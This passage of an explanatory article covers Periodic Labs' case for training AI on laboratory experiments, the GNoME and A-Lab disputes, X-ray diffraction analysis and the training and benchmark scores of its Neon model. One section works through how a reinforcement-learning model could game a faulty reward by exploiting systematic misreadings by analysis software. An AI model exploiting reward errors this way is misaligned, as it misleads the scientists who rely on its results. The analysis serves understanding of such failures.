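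The smaller blocks had lower prices per share, as often happens when earlier investments convert into shares, so some of that money may have arrived before June. Forge puts the total raised at $1.07 billion. The valuation had risen nearly sixfold since the launch. Contrary Research, writing about the earlier $7 billion talks, attributed the increase to early sales rather than a scientific breakthrough.

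### The reader who knows everything

On The Frontier, Fedus made the case for laboratories with a thought experiment. He imagines a superintelligent system that has surveyed everything people know. It works out which findings are consistent with one another, throws out the dubious ones, runs some simulations and arrives at several hypotheses about the world. Fedus argues that without a way to act on these hypotheses, the system can only go on thinking, because it takes an experiment to find out which one is true.

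Probability theory makes the point precisely. For two rival hypotheses, A and B:

odds of A after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if A) / P(evidence if B)

If every published result is equally likely under A and B, the fraction equals 1, and a reader who starts at even odds stays there, no matter how clever they are. Now suppose an untested compound has an 80% chance of superconducting at the temperature of liquid nitrogen under A, and a 10% chance under B. If a laboratory makes the compound and it superconducts, the reader's odds become 8 to 1 for A. If it doesn't, they become 4.5 to 1 for B.

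The example shows that some questions need new measurements, but it assumes a perfect reader, and real models are far from perfect. The existing literature may contain evidence that would separate A from B if someone connected it. In that case, a better model would make progress without new experiments. The founders therefore also need to show that missing data, not weak reasoning, limits AI in science today.

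### Running out of text

Part of their answer is that models have little left to learn from the internet. In *Investing in Periodic Labs*, his investor's statement for a16z, Midha (2025) wrote that the best models had trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens and that "the internet has been exhausted". That was too strong, at least as a limit on training, because DeepSeek-V4 trained on 33 trillion tokens the following year.

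When Midha asked why general models would not eventually solve problems in physics anyway, Fedus agreed that scaling laws, the regular gains from more data and computing power, still held, but said it mattered what they measured. A model trained on internet text improves predictably at tasks resembling that text. His co-founder Cubuk said that performance on unfamiliar tasks also follows a power law, but that the slope may be too shallow to be useful. He and Fedus had seen this in work on image recognition.

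In the simplest case, the error is proportional to N^(−a), where N is the amount of training data and a is the slope. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/a) times as much data. That is four times as much with a slope of 0.5, about a thousand times with 0.1, and about a million times with 0.05. If physics experiments differ enough from web pages, collecting experimental data is a much quicker way to reduce the error than collecting more web pages.

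These slopes are illustrative, and we can't infer the slope for materials science from image recognition. That slope may also change as general models learn to reason and use tools. Cubuk said that Periodic starts from a model someone else has pretrained, adds scientific knowledge and then applies reinforcement learning, so the company benefits whenever general models improve.

### "Terrible at physics", a year later

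In the same statement, from September 2025, Midha wrote that AI models were "still terrible at physics, chemistry, and the many applied fields" of physical science. Midha had just invested in Periodic Labs, which proposed to fix this. Midha had tested models at Stanford on analysing data from condensed-matter experiments, which study solids and liquids, but the statement includes no scores.

It is now out of date as a description of mathematical physics. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model directed about ten thousand agents for about 88 hours and produced a proof connected with the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October covered 17 fields, including mathematical physics. In November the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a paper on quantum gravity that he had developed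 using about 400 million tokens of GPT-6 Astra. AIAIAI.FYI's *Science* notes that the paper reproduces a known correction to the entropy of black holes and that no experiment has tested it.

All of this work derives consequences from equations, whereas Midha's test was about making sense of measurements. In October 2026, Weil, who had left OpenAI in April, said that frontier models were not yet changing chemistry as they had changed software and mathematics, because the field is more experimental and "the models need to see that data". Stanciuc (2026) quotes the remark in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*, a report on Weil's new company, which is building an automated chemistry laboratory. Weil therefore shares Fedus's commercial interest in the argument, though he also spent months running the science unit of a company that relied mainly on general models.

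### What the published record leaves out

Periodic's founders consider scientific papers a poor training set. One of the company's engineers looked up a physical property and found reported values that differed by many orders of magnitude. A model trained on those values can at best reproduce the spread. Cubuk said that published formation enthalpies, which measure the energy of assembling atoms into a given structure, are so noisy that a model trained on them cannot predict new values well. Papers also omit details, and Fedus told The Frontier that the phrase "we synthesised this material" can hide a million degrees of freedom.

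Most failed experiments are missing from published papers. Suppose chemists try 100 recipes and 10 work, and they publish all 10 successes but only one of the 90 failures. A model trained on their papers would learn from data with a 91% success rate, when the true rate is 10%. Adding more papers with the same bias would not correct this.

Notebooks full of failures at universities and companies could fill much of the gap. Fedus argues that results are of little use without their context. If someone handed him a physics simulation from 20 years ago, he would not know what its author had wanted to find out or whether the result counted as a success. Periodic wants to record the hypothesis, how the experiment went and the result together.

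That reply works against relying on old archives, but less well against commissioning new measurements. Drug companies have long paid contractors such as WuXi AppTec to make hundreds of versions of a promising molecule, and an AI company could likewise buy experiments and specify what the contractor must record. Fedus's favourite example also supports using outside laboratories. He credits the success of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, to decades of data on protein structures, which laboratories around the world had produced for their own purposes.

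Owning a laboratory lets a model choose an experiment and use the result to choose the next one without waiting for a contractor. Cubuk thinks this is essential, because even the smartest people try many times before they discover anything. Owning a laboratory is also expensive, and Contrary Research lists the cost of several years without a clear result among Periodic Labs' main risks.

Besides the shortage of data, there was what Fedus calls an intelligence bottleneck. Soon after Periodic set up a small laboratory, its scientists and engineers told him that they could not make sense of everything it produced and needed help. This is a reason to combine laboratories with language models, but it also means that better general models would be valuable to any laboratory with plenty of data.

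### A check on claims about matter

The other reason to run experiments is to train models. In mathematics, a proof checker can supply the trustworthy reward that reinforcement learning needs. But 机器之心 writes that no formal system can establish whether a new material will superconduct at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, or whether an alloy will crack when hot. Periodic plans to take the reward from experiments instead, or as Fedus puts it, "nature is our RL environment".

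The main alternative to experiments is simulation. A computer can estimate the properties of thousands of candidate materials while a furnace heats one, and the estimates can serve as rewards. The founders use simulations too, but they trust the experiment when the two disagree. If a simulator is wrong about some class of materials, reinforcement learning will steer the model towards the error, as it does with a flawed reward model. Cubuk added that some properties depend on defects and fine structure that nobody can yet simulate. He thinks measured properties such as strength or toughness are much harder for a model to game.

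Midha went further and wrote that after making a material "you know definitively whether you were right". That claim is hard to reconcile with the founders' complaint about the literature. Fedus says that two groups can do the same experiment and reach different conclusions, and Periodic's own experiments are open to the same problem. A sample may contain impurities, and a failed synthesis may only mean that the furnace was too cool. Fedus himself distinguishes valid negative results from sloppy work. A laboratory can repeat doubtful measurements and keep its methods constant, which should reduce the noise, but its reward will always be noisier than a proof checker's.

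### Discovery Loop and experiments without a laboratory

Jeff Dean, one of Google's leading AI scientists until August 2026, is taking a different approach. He co-wrote the 2022 review of sparse models with Fedus and invested in Periodic's first round. In August he founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, and on 2 December he announced in *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) that it had raised $1.2 billion. The company had 43 people and had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents try to improve its models and computing systems. The loop count measures activity, and Dean did not list any scientific discoveries.

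Discovery Loop's agents propose an experiment, run it, study the result and try again, as Periodic's are meant to, but they are starting with machine learning, where experiments run entirely on computers. An agent can get a real result by changing how a small model trains and measuring the new error. No furnaces are needed, and thousands of experiments can run at once. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, reports that later targets include better medicines and cheaper solar energy.

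Fedus had answered this argument before Discovery Loop existed. He told Midha that a coding model that improves its own software may get better very quickly and may help a cancer researcher analyse data, but it will not then cure cancer, because it lacks the knowledge and has never practised on the problem. Discovery Loop's later targets will also need physical tests, since only a measurement can confirm that a new solar cell works. Discovery Loop could leave those tests to partners and focus on building a better researcher first.

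Which approach is better depends largely on how well research skills transfer between fields. The case for Periodic's laboratory assumes that skills learned from text and code transfer poorly to physical experiments, but the company's business needs lessons from superconductors to transfer well to the other materials its customers work with. Fedus has called it an open question how much learning about superconductivity will help with magnetism, and he suspects that fluid mechanics may be very different. If skills also transfer poorly between physical fields, Periodic will have to collect new data for each one it enters.

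## How Periodic Labs trains on experiments, and its results

Periodic Labs searches for materials in a repeating cycle. Its staff and models choose a compound, work out a recipe, make it in the laboratory and identify what came out of the furnace. They then revise their predictions and begin again. *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 网易, describes this cycle.

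### The loop

Periodic Labs chooses compounds using published papers, earlier experiments and simulation. No Priors' *AI for Atoms* (2026), a summary of an interview with Fedus, describes a central model that directs specialised neural networks and takes in the literature and laboratory data. A simulator estimates the energy of each proposed arrangement of atoms, so the lab can avoid using furnace time on candidates that would probably fall apart.

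A recipe then specifies the starting powders, their proportions, the temperature and the heating time. According to Contrary Research, robotic powder synthesis uses automated equipment to mix and grind the powders and examine the product. At Periodic, the finished samples go on trays to an X-ray diffractometer, which identifies the crystals in them.

机器之心 reports that Periodic first asked its scientists to wear GoPro cameras around the laboratory to capture the context of each run. They didn't like it, and the company switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks. Fedus started with materials partly because they suit this kind of loop. Experiments are fairly quick, the signal is reasonably clear, and good simulators already exist for many compounds.

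AI runs only part of Periodic's experimental cycle so far. According to 网易's *OpenAI前高管用Kimi训出万亿参数模型，部分能力超GPT-6，已接入材料实验室* (2026), the company said in September 2026 that its Menlo Park laboratory could run 24 hours a day and that it had built a computing system for large physical simulations. Its first model, Periodic Neon, was analysing the X-ray results, and the company was still working on having it plan experiments, design recipes and decide what to try next.

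Automated laboratories that run around the clock are no longer unusual. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes them in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, and asks whether anyone can trust them to get the experiments right. Two projects that Cubuk worked on before Periodic show why that question is hard to answer.

### GNoME and the meaning of "stable"

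GNoME, which Amil Merchant, Cubuk and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2023, automated the choice of compound. The system generated candidate crystals, for instance by swapping elements in known ones, and a neural network predicted their energies. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation, rather than a laboratory experiment, checked the most promising candidates, and the results became training data for the next round. Over several rounds, the share of proposed structures that passed the check rose from under 6% to over 80%.

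A compound counts as stable here if no combination of competing compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound AB with an energy of −0.60 electronvolts (eV) per atom, taking the pure elements as zero. The candidate A₃B has four atoms, and the same atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A:

energy of the competitors = (2 × −0.60 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −0.30 eV per atom

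If A₃B's formation energy is −0.25 eV per atom, it is unstable by 0.05, even though forming it from pure A and B would release energy. At −0.35, it would be stable.

GNoME found 2.2 million structures more stable than the alternatives known beforehand. Only about 380,000 still counted as stable once the team also compared the new structures with one another.

The calculations treat crystals as perfectly ordered and at absolute zero, whereas a furnace may run at 1,200 kelvin. At that temperature, mixing equal amounts of two elements at random over the same positions lowers the free energy by about 0.07 eV per atom in those positions, which is enough to reverse the result in the example. A calculation can therefore predict an ordered compound when the furnace will produce a disordered mixture.

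Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, reviewed the GNoME predictions in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024. They called the method promising but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many entries were close variants of known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which are poor ingredients for a product. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, 736 by the paper's count. These are good evidence that the energy calculations can identify real compounds, but they do not show how many of the other predictions are new or worth making.

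### A-Lab's 41 compounds

A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to make predicted materials in a furnace. Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues, including Cubuk, described it in *Nature* alongside the GNoME paper. They chose 58 target compounds, mostly oxides and phosphates, using stability calculations from the Materials Project, a public database, and from Google DeepMind.

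Models trained on published recipes suggested the starting powders and temperatures. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, moved them through box furnaces, ground up the products and placed them in a diffractometer. Software then estimated how much of each sample was the target. If the target made up less than half of a sample, another program proposed a new recipe based on the reactions already observed and the calculated energies.

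The team reported making 41 of the 58 targets (71%) in 17 days, but only 37% of the 355 recipes A-Lab tried produced their target. The failed recipes showed which intermediate compounds had formed, and so which routes to avoid.

In an account of Periodic, BestHub still presents the 41 compounds as a demonstration that AI-driven experimentation is feasible. Whether the compounds were new depends on how one interprets their X-ray patterns.

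### How to read an X-ray pattern

A crystal contains regularly spaced planes of atoms, and X-rays scatter from each plane. Waves from neighbouring planes reinforce one another when the extra distance one of them travels is a whole number of wavelengths. For one wavelength, this gives Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d the distance between planes and θ the angle between the beam and the planes. A common laboratory source produces X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With planes 3.0 ångströms apart, sin θ is 1.54/6.0, or 0.257, and θ is 14.9°. Instruments report 2θ, so the peak appears at 29.7°. If the spacing grows by 1%, the peak moves to 29.4°.

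Different sets of planes give different peaks, and the pattern of peaks helps to identify the crystal. But in a powder, the tiny crystals point in every direction. According to MIT News, they share the same lattice but no longer carry the full three-dimensional structure of a single large crystal. The result is one line of peaks, which may overlap.

A real sample can also contain leftover ingredients and by-products, each with its own peaks. Trace impurities produce faint signals, and very small grains blur the peaks. A person may need several hours to analyze one sample, according to *我国自主研制智能衍射分析工具MatDiffract正式上线* (朱, 2026), a report on new Chinese analysis software.

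Ordered and disordered crystals can be especially hard to tell apart. In a brass with equal numbers of copper and zinc atoms, the ordered form has one element at the corners of each cubic cell and the other at its centre, while the disordered form has both elements spread randomly over all the positions. An atom scatters X-rays roughly in proportion to its number of electrons, which is 29 for copper and 30 for zinc. Both forms have main peaks with a strength proportional to (30 + 29)², or 3,481. The ordered form also has extra peaks, but their strength is proportional to (30 − 29)², or 1, so they are easily lost in the background.

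Elements with very different numbers of electrons are easier to tell apart. By the same arithmetic, the extra peaks for magnesium and nickel, with 12 and 28 electrons, would be 16% as strong as the main ones. If a careful analyst looks for them and finds none, the crystal is probably disordered.

### The dispute over A-Lab

In a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues went through A-Lab's patterns and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They counted 43 claimed materials, two more than the headline figure. About two thirds were probably known disordered compounds that the software had matched to the predicted ordered versions. In other cases, they argued, the fit to the data was poor, the software had identified the wrong structure, or the compound was already known.

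Ceder, who led the project, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, which mixed, heated and measured as intended, but a weaker one of the count of 41 compounds, which depends on the automated analysis. The critics disputed what the products were and whether anyone had made them before.

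A diffractometer produces a list of angles and intensities, which a person or program must classify as "success" or "failure" before Periodic can use it as a reward.

### How a model could learn from a misread sample

Suppose a laboratory gives its model a reward of 1 whenever the analysis software finds the target compound. The model can propose either a new compound that forms in 10% of attempts or the ordered version of a well-known alloy. The alloy always comes out disordered, but the software misidentifies it as the ordered target 90% of the time. The average reward is therefore 0.1 for the new compound and 0.9 for the alloy. Reinforcement learning will push the model towards the alloy, and running more experiments will push it further in that direction.

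The instruments and software that produce the reward can make systematic errors, and the model can learn to exploit them without any intention to deceive. A chatbot trained with RLHF has the same problem when its reward model favours well-presented wrong answers. Cubuk's view that measured properties are hard to game is right about the material itself, since a weak alloy stays weak whatever the model proposes, but not necessarily about the measurement.

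An automated laboratory that rewarded any sudden fall in electrical resistance could reward an impurity instead of a superconductor, as it would have with LK-99, a lead compound containing copper. In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that LK-99 superconducted above room temperature, citing among other evidence a sharp drop in resistance near 105 °C. Copper sulphide, an impurity in the samples, changes its crystal structure at about that temperature, and researchers elsewhere found that pure LK-99 is an insulator.

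A laboratory can guard against these errors by combining methods. Neutron measurements can often distinguish elements that look alike in X-ray measurements, and a suspected superconductor can be tested for whether it expels magnetic fields as well as for zero electrical resistance. Repeating an experiment reduces the effect of random noise, but it doesn't help if the software misreads the pattern the same way each time. More tests make each reward slower and more expensive to produce, so a laboratory could save them for the most surprising results.

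### Training Periodic Neon

Neon is Periodic's attempt to improve the reading step. The company built it from Kimi K2.6, a later version of the Chinese mixture-of-experts model Kimi K2, with about 1 trillion parameters. NetEase reported on 16 September that Periodic first continued training the model on scientific papers, code and its own laboratory data, then applied reinforcement learning using the laboratory data.

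The first of these stages, often called mid-training, continues pretraining on specialised text and data. NetEase (网易) reports that this dataset was doubling in size every month, and that reinforcement learning worked better after mid-training.

Mid-training might help because reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that the model sometimes produces. Kimi K2.6 succeeded on 2.7% of Periodic's test samples. If a model had that chance on every sample and tried each one eight times, it would get at least one correct answer on only 20% of the samples, and the rest would give it nothing to reinforce. If mid-training raised the success rate to 20%, the model would get at least one correct answer on 83% of the samples. In practice some samples are much harder than others, but the principle is the same.

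Neon interprets XRD patterns using software that Periodic built and calls a scientific harness. The harness gives the model the details of the experiment, databases of known materials and XRD analysis tools. Analysing one sample can take over an hour. Training used about 1,300 Nvidia H200 chips at its peak, and it did not have to pause for new furnace experiments because the model could train on stored results.

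That makes the training practical, but it also means that "nature is our RL environment" describes Neon only loosely. A model that practises on a stored pattern is judged on how it interprets a finished experiment, rather than on whether a recipe it chose produces the material. Periodic is still working towards the latter, where rewards would come more slowly.

### Neon's scores

Periodic tested Neon on FrontierXRD, a set of 134 real samples that it chose for their difficulty. Among the complex samples with an accepted answer, patterns contained an average of about five phases, or distinct crystalline materials. Neon succeeded on 55.3%. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading general models at the time, succeeded on about 40%, and GPT-6 Astra also scored below Neon. Neon cost a little over $4 per sample and the other two about $7 each, or roughly $8 per success for Neon and $18 for Claude.

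With 134 samples, chance could move a score by about eight points either way, so Neon's lead over Claude is probably real on this test. All the models used Periodic's harness, which makes the comparison fairer, although only Neon had been trained for this kind of work. At a similar cost per sample, the harness succeeded 3.8 times as often as a setup combining Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with standard XRD tools.

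The laboratory data may account for only part of Neon's rise from 2.7% to 55.3%. General models reached 40% without Periodic's training, so some of the gain may come from learning to use the tools and carry out long analyses. To measure the data's contribution, Periodic would have to train a second model in the same way on public data alone and compare the two.

网易's headline comparison of 1,300 chips with 100,000 is misleading because the smaller number covers only Periodic's own training, not the computing power that Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, had already used for pretraining. Still, Periodic showed that a small company can specialise an open model and beat much larger competitors at a narrow task.

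No outside group has evaluated Neon on FrontierXRD. Public XRD tests for language models measure different skills. Some use multiple-choice questions about diffraction, while in others the model gets a picture of a pattern and the crystal's structure, and must match the peaks to the planes that produced them. Specialised models are tested separately. In 2024, MIT News described one that worked out crystal structures from powder patterns and was right about 67% of the time. Its score isn't comparable with Neon's, because finding the structure of one unknown crystal is a different problem from naming several crystals in a mixture.

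FrontierXRD is closer to daily laboratory work than the public tests are. But there is no independent record of what real samples contain, so the accepted answers are interpretations. If Periodic's experts tended to overlook disorder, a model could score well by overlooking it too. A useful check would be to mix weighed amounts of known crystals, both ordered and disordered, and see whether Neon can identify them.

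### Superconductors, customers and transfer

Periodic's most ambitious target is a superconductor that works above 200 kelvin (−73 °C), as TBPN Digest's *Periodic Labs emerges from stealth to build AI scientists for materials discovery* (2025) reports. Hydrogen-rich compounds already superconduct above that temperature, but only at more than a million times atmospheric pressure, so reaching the target would be a real advance only if the material worked at practical pressures.

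The record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure had been about 133 kelvin since 1993, set in a copper oxide containing mercury. In March 2026 Liangzi Deng, Paul Chu and colleagues at the University of Houston reported 151 kelvin in the same family of material. They compressed it, cooled it and then released the pressure quickly, which preserved part of the gain from compression. Periodic would have to beat that result by about 50 kelvin.

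Neon's skill is only part of what this requires. XRD can show that the laboratory made the intended crystal, but testing whether the crystal superconducts requires electrical and magnetic measurements. Periodic's laboratory is running experiments on superconductors and magnetic materials, but as of December 2026 the company does not appear to have published a new material of either kind. Its September announcements were about the model, the computing systems and the laboratory.

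Periodic's commercial work is further along. 网易 reports that the company is helping a semiconductor manufacturer remove heat from chips, and is training custom agents to analyse the manufacturer's experimental data and speed up its research. The work is hard to assess because Periodic has not disclosed the customer's name, the contract's value or the results.

The founders leave open whether training on one class of materials helps with another, and the company has one early result on the question. It tested Neon on 198 more samples from chemical systems that it had removed from the training data. Neon again beat the general models, though Periodic acknowledges that these samples were easier than those in FrontierXRD. The result suggests that Neon learned more than the patterns of particular compounds. But the instrument and the task were the same, and a harder test would be whether training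 on superconductors helps a model design a better magnet or a material that carries heat away from a chip.
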